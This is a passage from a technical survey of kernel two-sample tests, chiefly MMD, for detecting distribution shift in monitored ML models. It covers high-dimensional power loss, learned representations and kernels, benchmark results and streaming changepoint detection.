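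The MMD test often loses power much faster against changes that leave the mean alone than against shifts in the mean, because distances between inputs become nearly equal in high dimensions. For a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions, the squared distance between two inputs averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 9. In 10,000 dimensions it averages 20,000, with a standard deviation of 283, or 1.4% of the average.

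Yan and Zhang use this fact to expand the kernel around the average squared distance. Over such a narrow range, the kernel's curve is almost a straight line, and if it were exactly straight, MMD would depend only on the means. A change in total variance (the sum of the coordinates' variances) still affects MMD because it moves the average distance to a different part of the curve. Changes in individual variances and correlations that leave the total unchanged appear only in the next, much smaller term. Changes in skewness and tail heaviness appear in later terms.

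For normal inputs with equal means, the same approach gives an approximate signal-to-noise ratio. Assume nearly uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 and the median heuristic's bandwidth, γ² = 2d. Let S be the sum of the squared changes in the entries of the covariance matrix, and let T be the change in total variance. Then

signal/noise ≈ n(S + T²/2)/(8√2 d^1.5).

The next table gives estimates of how much data the test needs for 80% power, calculated from this ratio and the earlier formula for the mean.

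| Change | Inputs per sample, d = 100 | Inputs per sample, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every variance rises by 10% | 600 | 60 |
| The mean moves by one standard deviation in total | 80 | 710 |
| Neighbouring coordinates gain a correlation of 0.5, halving with each step | 460 | 4,600 |
| One coordinate's variance rises from 1 to 4 | 2,100 | 2.1 million |
| One pair's correlation falls from 0.9 to 0 | 18,000 | 17 million |

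An increase in the variance of every coordinate becomes easier to detect as d grows, because each coordinate adds to the total change. The fault in the customer table, which broke the link between income and spending, becomes very hard to detect if the table has many other columns. With 100 columns, the test needs about 18,000 rows per sample, although a plot of the two affected columns would reveal the fault in a few dozen rows. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, so the true MMD is still above zero, but the other columns supply nearly all the noise in the estimate.

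These estimates help explain the simulations by Hu and Lin, in which MMD lost power much faster against a change in only a few variances than against a shift in the mean.

### Thresholds for higher moments

Yan and Zhang also derive general thresholds for the differences the test can detect as the dimension and the total sample size N grow together, where N = 2n for samples of equal size. These thresholds depend on moments. The first moments are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, the third describe skewness, and the fourth describe, among other things, how heavy the tails are.

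| Growth of N | Value at d = 10,000 | What the test mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than √d | 100 | Means and total variance |
| Slower than d^1.5 | 1 million | Means and covariances |
| Slower than d^3.5 | 100 trillion | The first four moments |

If two distributions have the same means and covariances, and the sample size N grows more slowly than d^1.5, where d is the dimension, the test's power tends to its false alarm rate under some technical conditions. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would then detect a real shift only about 5% of the time.

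The thresholds are rates of growth with unspecified constants, so power does not jump when N passes √d, which is 100 in 10,000 dimensions. In the table above, the widespread change in correlation needs N of about 9,200, or 92 times √d. A monitor that compares two samples of 1,000 images, each with 10,000 pixels, has N = 2,000. That is enough to detect many changes in brightness or overall contrast, but probably too small for a change in correlations and far too small for a change in skewness alone.

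Yan and Zhang checked the second threshold by comparing coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with coordinates drawn from a Poisson. Both distributions had mean 1 and variance 1, but the Poisson is skewed. In 50 dimensions, where d^1.5 is about 350, power stayed close to the false alarm rate for sample sizes well below 350.

The bandwidth affects power against these changes, though not against a shift in the mean. If the means and total variance stay the same but the covariances change, the signal-to-noise ratio for a Gaussian kernel is proportional to 1/γ². Using γ² = d instead of 2d would cut the data needed to detect the widespread change in correlation from 4,600 inputs per sample to about 2,300. Yan and Zhang found that, in 800 dimensions, smaller bandwidths gave more power against such a change. At a fixed bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel did best, followed by the Laplace and rational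 quadratic kernels and then energy distance. But γ² must still grow in proportion to d, or the signal will collapse as it did with γ = σ.

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* derives conditions under which power tends to 1, without assuming that inputs are linear combinations of independent variables. These conditions are stricter than Yan and Zhang's thresholds. They require N to grow somewhat faster than d if a change in covariance affects nearly all the coordinates. For a difference in third moments, they require N to grow faster than d³ even in the most favourable case, and d³ is a trillion when inputs have 10,000 dimensions. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Yan and Zhang's simulation with 50 dimensions suggests that d^1.5 is a more accurate threshold for third moments.

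The same paper describes a 2021 result by Zhu and Shao for dimensions that grow faster than the sample size. They proved that the permutation MMD test has no useful power if the differences in means and total variance are small enough and the sum of the squared changes in the covariance matrix grows more slowly than d. A version of the test that uses a normal threshold can detect some of the same changes with power tending to 1 when N grows fast enough relative to d, which provides far more data for each coordinate than Zhu and Shao assumed.

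### Comparing coordinates before adding them up

The Gaussian kernel sums the squared differences over all coordinates, then applies a decaying exponential to the total. In high dimensions the total hardly varies, so the exponential's curvature has little effect. Several newer tests instead compare each coordinate's distribution separately and combine the results.

In *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, Zhang and Feng (2026) pool the reference and recent values in each coordinate and rank them. They then use a likelihood ratio to compare the proportions of reference and recent values below each possible cutoff. One score takes the largest discrepancy over all cutoffs, another sums the discrepancies with more weight on the tails, and a third compares ranks on a log-odds scale. Because the scores use only ranks, extreme values cannot dominate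 them. The scores can also detect changes in the shape of a coordinate's distribution that leave its mean and variance unchanged.

There are then two ways to combine the coordinates. A SUM test adds their scores, which works well when many coordinates change a little. A MAX test keeps only the largest score, which works well when a few coordinates change a lot. The operator usually does not know which to expect, so Zhang and Feng also combine the two p-values, p₁ and p₂, with a Cauchy combination. With equal weights, it is

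p = ½ − (1/π) arctan{½ tan[π(½ − p₁)] + ½ tan[π(½ − p₂)]}.

If the SUM test gives a p-value of 0.4 and the MAX test gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.002. Combining the tests therefore makes the p-value about twice as large as choosing the better test in advance would.

These tests take their thresholds from large-sample formulas, so they need no permutations. The theory allows the dimension to grow as a power of the sample size, but it requires the coordinates to be weakly dependent. The tests cannot reliably detect a change that affects only the dependence between coordinates, such as the broken link in the customer table.

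Ranking whole inputs instead of single coordinates is another option, but it can fail badly in high dimensions. The rank energy test assigns the pooled inputs to random points in a unit cube to minimize the total squared distance. Each input's point serves as its rank, and the test compares the two samples' ranks using energy distance. Ghosh, Sherkar and colleagues (2026) tried it in *High-dimensional two-sample testing* with 20 inputs per sample in 2 to 2,048 dimensions, repeating each experiment 500 times.

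In one experiment, every coordinate was shifted by half a standard deviation, and the test lost power rapidly as the dimension rose, even though Ψ grew from 0.7 to 22.6. In another, every variance was doubled, and power stayed near 5% in every dimension.

The first shift is easy to detect from the original distances. In 2,048 dimensions, the squared distance averages 4,096 within a sample and 4,608 between samples, with a standard deviation of roughly 140. The test loses this information when it assigns the ranks. In high dimensions, the total it minimizes is almost the same for every assignment, so the one it selects is nearly arbitrary and mixes the two samples.

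Replacing the cube with a mixture of two very different normal distributions restored power against the mean shift for one mixture but not for another. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no outside reference points. It pools the samples and assigns each input to a different input, using every input exactly once as a target, so that the total distance is as small as possible. Such an assignment is called a derangement. If the samples differ, most inputs should be assigned to others from their own sample, so the test reports a shift when unusually few inputs are matched across samples.

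The test uses ordinary distances because squared distances can hide a change in variance. If every variance doubles from 1 to 2, the typical squared distances are 2d within the reference sample, 4d within the recent sample and 3d between them. Two matches between samples then total 6d, the same as one match within each sample. The ordinary distances are 1.41√d, 2√d and 1.73√d respectively, so two matches between samples total 3.46√d, slightly more than the 3.41√d for one match within each. The derangement with the smallest total distance therefore tends to match points within the same sample.

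When the sample size is fixed and the dimension grows, this derangement test relies on differences in means and total variance, as the MMD test does. Ghosh and colleagues also developed a version that measures the distance between two points by adding up the absolute differences between their coordinates. It can distinguish distributions that have the same means and covariances but whose coordinates have differently shaped distributions. The average of this distance depends only on each coordinate's own distribution, so changes in the dependence between coordinates remain hard to detect.

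A compromise is to compare small groups of coordinates. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, define a distance between inputs that is sensitive to differences in the distributions of such groups. Their test takes its threshold from a t-distribution instead of permutations, and its running time grows linearly with the dimension. If income and spending are in the same group, the test can detect a change in their relationship. It can still easily miss changes in the dependence between groups, so the operator needs some idea of which coordinates belong together.

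## Recovering power with shorter representations and better kernels

An operator who cannot collect more data can still increase the MMD test's power by changing the inputs it compares or the kernel it uses to score their similarity. The usual way to change the inputs is to replace each one with a representation, a shorter vector computed from it. The operator can also replace the default Gaussian kernel with one that suits the data better.

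Choosing a shorter representation also changes the kernel, because if φ(x) is the representation of input x, then k(φ(x), φ(y)) is a kernel on the original inputs. In practice, operators normally fix φ before any recent data arrive, so the permutation test keeps its guarantee on false alarms. But tuning a kernel to the two samples under test can break that guarantee.

### How much of the shift a representation must keep

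Against a weak shift in the mean, the test needs about 7√d/Ψ² inputs per sample. Shortening an image from 3,072 coordinates to 32 divides √d by 9.8, so the test gains power if the shorter representation keeps more than about a tenth of Ψ². This estimate assumes that the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, both before and after shortening.

A random projection, which multiplies each input by a random matrix, saves computing time but reduces power. Under the same assumptions, 32 random directions capture about 1% of Ψ² on average (32/3,072), and the test would need 9.8 times as much data as on the full image.

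Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the training data vary most, but other directions may reveal a shift better. In the customer table, the sum of income and spending accounts for 95% of the variance and their difference for 5%, so PCA with one component would keep only the sum. However, the database fault changes the difference far more than the sum.

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, and the code then serves as the representation. An operator can also use a pretrained embedding, meaning the inner activations of a network already trained, often on other data.

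The monitored model's class probabilities are the representation that takes the least extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. Rabanser and colleagues cite a theoretical reason for using them to detect label shift. If the classifier's confusion matrix (its table of true against predicted classes) is invertible, any change in the class proportions also changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

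With any learned representation, the reference sample should contain only inputs that the network was not trained on. Classifiers are often more confident on their training images than on new ones, and this difference could cause a test to signal a shift when there is none.

### A shift that disappears from the outputs

Suppose a pneumonia model produces the same distribution of scores for women as for men and flags 10% of each. Among flagged patients, 80% of the men and 40% of the women have pneumonia. If the share of women then rises from 50% to 75%, the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia falls from 60% to 50%. The shift changes the distribution of the X-ray images but not of the scores, so no test on the scores can detect it, however large the sample.

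The shift still matters here, because the share of flagged patients who are ill falls from 60% to 50%. If the model had been equally accurate for women and men, the shift would have been harmless, and a test on the scores would have avoided a needless alarm. The operator cannot tell from the scores alone whether the shift is harmful.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that a shift can vanish when many inputs share one representation, but speculated that this would be exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary arranged it. Later experiments on medical images found a real case in which a shift nearly vanished this way.

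### The Failing Loudly benchmark

The benchmark in *Failing Loudly*, from 2019, shaped much of the later work. Rabanser and colleagues used handwritten digits from MNIST, with 784 pixels each, and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates each. They applied ten kinds of shift:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths
- rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small perturbations calculated to fool a classifier
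- removal of images from one class
- two combinations of image changes with changes in the class proportions

Each shift came in versions that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The experiments used five random splits of the data and a false alarm rate of 5%, with 300 comparisons for each combination of test, representation and sample size. The recent sample ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because the computation they require grows with the square of the sample size. PCA, random projections and autoencoders reduced each image to 32 numbers, and the classifier produced ten probabilities.

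The alternative to MMD was a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each dimension of the representation, with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives the percentage of shifts each method detected.

| Representation | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 | KS, 100 | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 28% | 55% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| PCA | 38% | 55% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | 31% | 54% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
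| Untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 59% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Class probabilities | 35% | 50% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

An encoder with random weights gave the best representation for MMD, raising the detection rate by 15 percentage points at 100 images and by 6 at 1,000. Random projections made little difference to MMD and did not cause the large loss calculated above, probably because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

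Class probabilities were the best representation for the KS tests but the worst for MMD at 1,000 images. The median heuristic may explain this. A confident classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, so outputs for two different classes lie about 1.4 apart, and that distance sets the bandwidth. If the top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.98, the value of the Gaussian kernel barely changes. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so even a shift this small can have a large effect on its statistic.

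Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests on each feature did as well as a joint test despite the Bonferroni correction, but the shifts they used favour separate tests. Noise, rotation and missing classes all change the distributions of individual features, and they designed none of the shifts to alter only the dependence between features.

The averages also combine very easy shifts with nearly undetectable ones. With 1,000 images, MMD on the untrained autoencoder's codes detected 93% of large shifts, 44% of medium ones and 33% of small ones. KS tests on class probabilities detected 96%, 66% and 40%. For the weakest Gaussian noise, the detection rates were 7% for MMD and 10% for KS, barely above the false alarm rate.

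Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the reference images showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the recent images showed the same objects from behind. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST. In the training set, the sixes lean slightly to the right.

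### What the 2026 reproduction covers

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this benchmark in October 2026. Across sample sizes, their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The MMD rate at 1,000 images differed by 0.7 points. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for KS tests on random projections, and the team could not fully explain the one at 1,000 images.

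The reproduction covered only MMD and two KS tests, one on raw pixels and one on random projections. It did not include PCA, autoencoders or class probabilities, so the ranking of the best representations still depends on the original experiments.

Results differed greatly between the two datasets. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. When images from one class were missing, MMD detected the change 60% of the time on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while neither KS method exceeded 27% on MNIST or 13% on CIFAR-10. MMD detected 7% of the adversarial changes on CIFAR-10, and the KS tests detected none.

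The team also added an MMD test with 500 random Fourier features. It detected shifts about as often as the exact test, and its false alarm rate was consistent with 5% in 60 comparisons without a shift. A sliced Wasserstein test with a fixed distance threshold of 0.05 raised false alarms in at least half of those comparisons. A new representation changes the scale of every distance, so a threshold that suits one data set can be useless on another.

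Pullu and colleagues also ran an experiment on synthetic data streams in which the inputs keep the same distribution but the rule linking them to the class labels changes. Unlike an ordinary input monitor, each test received the labels along with the inputs. On two of the five families of streams, separate KS tests on each column detected none of the changes, while MMD and KS tests on random projections detected all of them. Projection helps because it mixes columns. For instance, a test on income minus spending can detect the broken link between the two in the customer table, which tests on the original columns cannot detect.

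### Outputs and features in medical images

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* compares KS tests on a model's class probabilities with MMD tests on image embeddings, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. For MMD, the researchers reduced each embedding to 32 principal components. They repeated every comparison 200 times, usually with 1,000 or 2,000 reference images and 100 to 1,000 recent ones.

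Class probabilities worked much better than embeddings when disease prevalence changed. MMD tests on embeddings detected fewer than half of these shifts on average, even with 1,000 images. The label-shift formula predicts this, since healthy and diseased images can look very similar except in the details the classifier has learned to detect.

When the proportion of women changed in the chest X-ray data, tests on class probabilities detected the shift less than 5% of the time. MMD on embeddings from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, detected it 85% of the time with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. With 250 mammography exams, tests on outputs detected 25% of scanner changes. Tests on every type of embedding detected at least 80%, except those on embeddings from a network with random weights.

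Detection depended heavily on the choice of network. The pneumonia model's embedding and one from a network trained to classify everyday photographs both missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with large samples. Self-supervised networks, including one trained only on everyday photographs, detected such subtle changes more often. Training a network to predict labels does less to preserve details unrelated to those labels. The success of the untrained autoencoder in *Failing Loudly* does not carry over to every kind of image, since random weights gave a weak result here.

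Since an operator does not know which shift will occur, the researchers combined the two approaches by calculating a p-value for each class probability and one for MMD, then applying a Bonferroni correction to the whole set. With 1,000 images, the combined test detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift. The false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

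The combination can also help identify the cause of an alarm. The researchers estimated the new class proportions from the model's outputs and resampled the reference images to match. They attributed the shift to prevalence if the difference in embeddings then disappeared, and to a change in the images themselves if it remained. With 1,000 test images, this procedure correctly identified 95% of pure prevalence shifts.

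A network's outputs can also lose information that its inner layers retain. Arnal and colleagues measured how far each input's activations lay from the average for each class, which gives ten numbers for a ten-class model. They ran the same KS tests on these distances and on the class probabilities. With 100 images per sample, average power was 41% for the distances and 25% for the probabilities. With 1,000 images, it was 80% and 59%, respectively.

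The distances outperformed the class probabilities most on blurred digits. When the strongest blur affected half the images in a sample of 100, tests using the distances had 92% power, compared with 5% for tests using the class probabilities. The distances did not improve detection of label shift, and the comparison did not include MMD.

### Choosing a kernel by its signal-to-noise ratio

A better kernel produces a larger MMD² relative to the random variation in its estimate. For a fixed shift and large n, the unbiased estimate is approximately normal, with mean MMD² and standard deviation σ₁/√n, where σ₁ depends on the kernel and on both distributions. If the test reports a shift when n × MMD²_u exceeds c, its power is approximately

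Φ(√n × MMD²/σ₁ − c/(√n σ₁)).

As n grows, the first term dominates. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* therefore chooses the kernel that maximizes an estimate of

J = MMD²/σ₁.

Maximizing MMD² alone would not work, because doubling every kernel value doubles MMD² without changing the test.

J is less reliable in high dimensions because σ₁ includes only the noise that the shift creates. In the power formula for a shift in the mean, σ₁ corresponds to the term 8Ψ²/n and leaves out 8d/n², the noise present even without a shift. The omitted term is larger when nΨ² is less than d, so the kernel with the highest J may not be the most powerful for weak shifts in many dimensions.

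The simplest use of J is to select the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. But a Gaussian kernel applies one bandwidth everywhere and treats all directions alike. One of the paper's test problems has nine clusters of points that are round in P but stretched in Q, each differently. A kernel that adapts to each cluster would detect the change with less data.

A deep kernel gains this flexibility from a neural network φ:

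k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here κ and q are Gaussian kernels, and ε is between 0 and 1. The network can learn to separate inputs that are close in the original space. The factor q keeps the kernel value small for very distant inputs, and ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network maps different inputs to the same vector.

The procedure is:

1. Split both the reference and the recent sample into a training part and a test part.
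2. Adjust the network, the two bandwidths and ε to increase the estimate of J on the training parts.
3. Fix the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test on the test parts.

The table compares the power of three tests. One uses a deep kernel, one uses a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth also maximizes J, and one uses the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the samples apart. The Higgs data come from particle physics and have four coordinates. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs from a later attempt to repeat the way CIFAR-10 was collected.

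| Comparison | Inputs per sample | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits | 200 | 18.8% | 55.5% | 19.3% |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | 36.3% | 99.6% | 64.6% |
| Real and generated digits | 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Higgs | 3,000 | 37.6% | 40.3% | 25.7% |
| Higgs | 5,000 | 65.9% | 69.9% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 31.6% | 74.4% | 45.2% |

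The deep kernel helped far more on images than on the four-coordinate Higgs data. These sample sizes count only the inputs in the final comparison. Training used a separate set, which for CIFAR-10.1 was another 1,000 images from each source.

The classifier test is almost a special case of MMD. If the kernel is ¼ when the classifier assigns both inputs to the reference sample and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. This kernel doesn't use the classifier's confidence. Power also depends on the training objective. Averaged over four benchmarks, the same form of deep kernel had 76% power when trained to maximize J, 65% when trained to maximize MMD, and 60% when trained as a classifier.

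### The price of splitting the data

If the operator selects a kernel and runs the test on the same inputs, the kernel will pick up chance differences between the samples. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that such a test reports shifts far too often when nothing has changed. Retraining the kernel after every shuffle would restore the test's guaranteed limit on false alarms, but 1,000 shuffles would require training the kernel 1,000 times.

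Splitting avoids this problem but leaves fewer inputs for the test. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions and Ψ = 1, the power is 91% with 100 inputs per sample. If the operator uses half of each sample to train a new kernel that is no better than the old one, the power falls to 54%.

A smaller training part leaves more data for the test but makes it harder to find a good kernel. The theory behind deep kernels suggests that, with N available inputs, the training part should grow roughly as N^(3/4), so its share of the data should shrink as N grows. The theory does not give the constant, so an operator cannot use this result alone to decide how to split a particular window.

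Monitoring adds a difficulty because every new window needs its own kernel. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* uses a fixed Gaussian kernel for this reason. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* proposes learning from related comparisons beforehand, so that a new comparison needs less training data. *LOTTERY* (2026) handles samples of unequal size by learning from reference inputs alone, which suits monitors with a large archive of reference data and a small recent window.

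Another option is to select the kernel using all the data and correct the test threshold, because the same data determined both the kernel and the test statistic. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) does this for weighted combinations of kernels from a fixed set. The correction does not extend to a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

### Combining many bandwidths

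Aggregated tests calculate MMD² with several kernels on the full samples and combine the results, so the user doesn't have to choose a single kernel. The best-known versions are MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, and MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues.

MMDAgg calculates MMD² with several kernels, each with its own threshold, and reports a shift if at least one value exceeds its threshold. It searches for the least strict thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at α. A Bonferroni correction, which would run each of r tests at level α/r, is stricter than necessary because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results on the same data. MMDAgg uses one set of reshuffled samples to calculate the thresholds for each candidate level, and a second set to estimate how often at least one kernel would give a false alarm.

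MMD-FUSE combines the estimates into one number before testing, as does the test in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023). According to *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025), the basic MMD-FUSE statistic is

(1/λ) log[average over kernels of exp(λ MMD²_k)],

where MMD²_k is the estimate for kernel k. When λ is large, the result is close to the largest estimate, and when λ is small, it is close to their average. The test then recalculates this number after every shuffle, which controls the false alarm rate.

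Taking the plain maximum would also be valid, but it could waste power. Suppose one kernel gives an estimate of 0.010 and rarely exceeds 0.001 when the data are shuffled, while another gives 0.020 but often reaches 0.030 under shuffling. The noisy kernel determines both the maximum and the threshold, so the test misses the strong evidence from the first kernel. Dividing each estimate by a measure of its variability before combining them prevents this. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) uses a normalized statistic of this kind.

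The program needs to compute the distances only once for all Gaussian bandwidths, but it repeats the shuffling calculations for each kernel. For r kernels and B shuffles, this takes about 2n²(d + rB) steps. With 1,000 inputs per sample, 3,072 coordinates, ten kernels and 1,999 shuffles, the total is 46 billion steps, compared with 8.1 billion for one kernel and 1,000 shuffles. MMDAgg takes even more steps. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran it with two separate sets of 1,999 reshuffled samples.

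Extra bandwidths cannot help much against a shift in the mean in an unknown direction, because a single Gaussian kernel already reaches the limit for any test. They help more when the shift changes correlations or fine structure, where the bandwidth affects power. They also depend on the operator including a suitable kernel. *DUAL* (2025) addresses this by training a diverse set of ten kernels instead of fixing them beforehand. In its experiments, power stayed fairly stable when the starting kernels were random, whereas MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE could not improve a poor starting set.

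The martingale test of Chatterjee and Ramdas combines kernels with less computation. It calculates one score per kernel, then measures the overall size of the scores, adjusting for their variances and correlations. This combined score has a known large-sample distribution, so the test needs no shuffles. In their simulations, using several kernels could raise power considerably.

### When high-dimensional data need no reduction

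The losses of power calculated for independent coordinates do not apply to data with a low intrinsic dimension. For example, images of one digit rotated by different angles form a curve in pixel space, so their intrinsic dimension is 1 regardless of the number of pixels.

Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, proved that power then depends on the intrinsic dimension, m, instead of the number of coordinates. They measured the shift by Δ, the integrated squared difference between the two densities on the curve or surface that contains the data. For densities with two derivatives, the test reliably detects a shift if Δ exceeds a constant times

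n^(−4/(m + 8)).

Detecting a Δ half as large takes 4.8 times as much data when m = 1, 8 times as much when m = 4, and 1,024 times as much when m = 32. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula.

The result requires the bandwidth to shrink slowly as the sample grows, roughly as n^(−1/(m + 8)), whereas the median heuristic's bandwidth approaches a fixed value. Cheng and Xie tested the result on a handwritten 8 rotated by random angles between 0° and 90°, with different distributions of angles in the two samples. Power did not decline as they enlarged the images from 100 to 1,600 pixels. The best of five bandwidths was 20 grey levels per pixel, compared with about 70 for the median heuristic.

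Smaller bandwidths can help here because some pairs of images have nearly the same angle and lie much closer together than the median distance. Data with 10,000 independent coordinates have almost no such pairs. An operator can check for them by plotting the distances between reference inputs before trying a bandwidth well below the median.

Noise limits this advantage. The guarantee still holds if the length of the noise, σ√d for noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, is at most a constant times the bandwidth. Adding pixels that carry both picture and noise also makes the distances between clean images grow like √d, so a suitable bandwidth can grow with them. In the rotation experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels had little effect on power except at the smallest bandwidth, 5 grey levels per pixel.

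Adding coordinates that contain only noise increases the length of the noise vector but doesn't change the distances between the noise-free inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.05 in each coordinate, its length is about 0.5 in 100 dimensions and 5 in 10,000. With a kernel bandwidth of 1, the noise in 10,000 dimensions hides the low-dimensional pattern, and a representation that removes the noise can restore power.

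Few real datasets lie exactly on a known curve or surface. Cheng and Xie also compared two samples of about 6,000 MNIST digits, one with an extra 2.5% of images from a small group of similar ones. A bandwidth much smaller than the median again performed better. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) cautions that the theory assumes a kernel that treats all directions alike, and that such a kernel may work poorly in practice even when the intrinsic dimension is low.

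## Running the test on a continuing stream

A permutation test at α = 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a single comparison, but a deployed monitor repeats the comparison every hour or every time an input arrives. If nothing has shifted, 100 independent checks give five false alarms on average.

Checks on a live stream are rarely independent. When the window moves forward one input at a time, neighbouring windows share nearly all their inputs, so false alarms arrive in clusters. Using the same reference sample for every check also makes the checks dependent. The permutation test guarantees a 5% false alarm rate only on average over possible reference samples, so a monitor with an unrepresentative sample may raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time for as long as it runs.

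A stricter α reduces false alarms but requires more permutations. An operator who runs 10,000 checks a year and accepts one false alarm a year needs α = 0.0001. Since M permutations can't give a p-value below 1/(1 + M), each check needs at least 9,999 permutations. With 1,000 inputs per sample, each check takes about 20 billion steps. Most detectors designed for streams therefore avoid permutations and update a running statistic as each input arrives.

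### Run length and delay

Two averages describe how well such a detector works. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. The average detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. In *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, Jiang and Bodenham (2026) average the delay over streams with no alarm before the change.

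A detector with an average run length of 10,000 observations can give a false alarm much earlier. If false alarms come at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 9.5% in the first 1,000 observations and 63% in the first 10,000. A stricter requirement limits the probability that the detector ever gives a false alarm.

Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both the run length and the delay, but by very different amounts. The classic example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 for cases where both densities, p and q, are known. It keeps a running total

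Z ← max(0, Z + log[q(x)/p(x)])

and gives an alarm when Z reaches h. Before the change the logarithm is negative on average, so Z stays near zero. Afterwards it averages KL(Q‖P), and Z climbs. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, show that the average run length is at least e^h, while the worst-case delay is at most h/KL(Q‖P) plus a term that does not depend on h.

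Multiplying the guaranteed run length by ten therefore adds only 2.3 to h. For a normal distribution whose mean moves by one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5, so the bound on the delay grows by fewer than five observations. Kernel detectors do not require p or q to be known, but their delay grows in much the same way.

### Fixed and moving references

With a fixed reference sample, slow drift accumulates until the monitor detects it, but the monitor also detects expected changes, such as those due to time of day. A moving reference, usually the window just before the latest one, adapts to the stream, so the monitor can miss slow drift altogether.

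A test that uses the previous window as its reference can miss slow drift. If the mean moves by 0.001 standard deviations with each input, adjacent windows of 100 inputs differ by 0.1 standard deviations, however long the drift continues. In 100 dimensions, the MMD test would need about 7,000 inputs per sample to detect a shift that small with 80% power. Against a fixed reference, the difference reaches 10 standard deviations after 10,000 inputs. A moving reference also limits the time available to detect a sudden change, because the discrepancy returns to zero once both windows contain only shifted inputs.

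*Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) uses a moving reference with a learned representation. The detector cuts the latest window into equal sub-windows and compares the average embeddings of the last two. The network then trains further on the same window, learning to pull samples from the same sub-window together and push samples from distant sub-windows apart. Distances between samples from the same sub-window set the next alarm threshold. This lets the detector follow a changing stream, but it doesn't compare the stream with the conditions a particular model was built for, so a monitor meant to protect that model also needs a fixed reference.

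### A window partly full of shifted inputs

Just after a sudden change, most of the recent window still comes from the old distribution. If a fraction f of its inputs has shifted, the window's mean embedding is (1 − f)μ_P + fμ_Q. Its distance from μ_P is f times the full distance, so

MMD² = f² MMD²(P, Q).

With 20 shifted inputs in a window of 100, MMD² is only 4% of its eventual value.

To see what this does to the delay, take a shift in the mean with signal-to-noise ratio Ψ in d dimensions. When the reference sample is much larger than the window, almost all the noise comes from the window. For a window of w inputs, of which s have shifted, the expected statistic in standard deviations is then about

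s²Ψ²/(w√(2d)).

The table uses Ψ = 1, d = 100 and an alarm threshold of 4 standard deviations, which is high because the monitor checks after every input.

| Window length | Expected statistic when the window is full | Shifted inputs before it reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.8 | never |
| 50 | 3.5 | never |
| 100 | 7.1 | 75 |
| 400 | 28 | 150 |
| 1,600 | 113 | 300 |

Windows of 25 and 50 inputs are too short, so an alarm depends on a chance fluctuation. For longer windows, quadrupling the length doubles the delay. The best window for this shift has about 57 inputs, but a shift half as large requires four times as many, and the operator does not know the size of the shift in advance. Long windows also lag behind gradual change. If the mean moves steadily, the average over a window is roughly what the mean was half a window ago.

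### Kernel scan and cumulative-sum statistics

The Scan B-statistic uses a fixed window. The detector stores N blocks of w reference inputs and the last w inputs from the stream. When a new input arrives, the detector:

1. drops the oldest input from the window;
2. computes the similarity of the new input to the rest of the window and to every reference block;
3. estimates MMD² between the window and each block, and averages the N estimates;
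4. divides by the standard deviation that this average has when nothing has changed, which the operator estimates beforehand from reference data.

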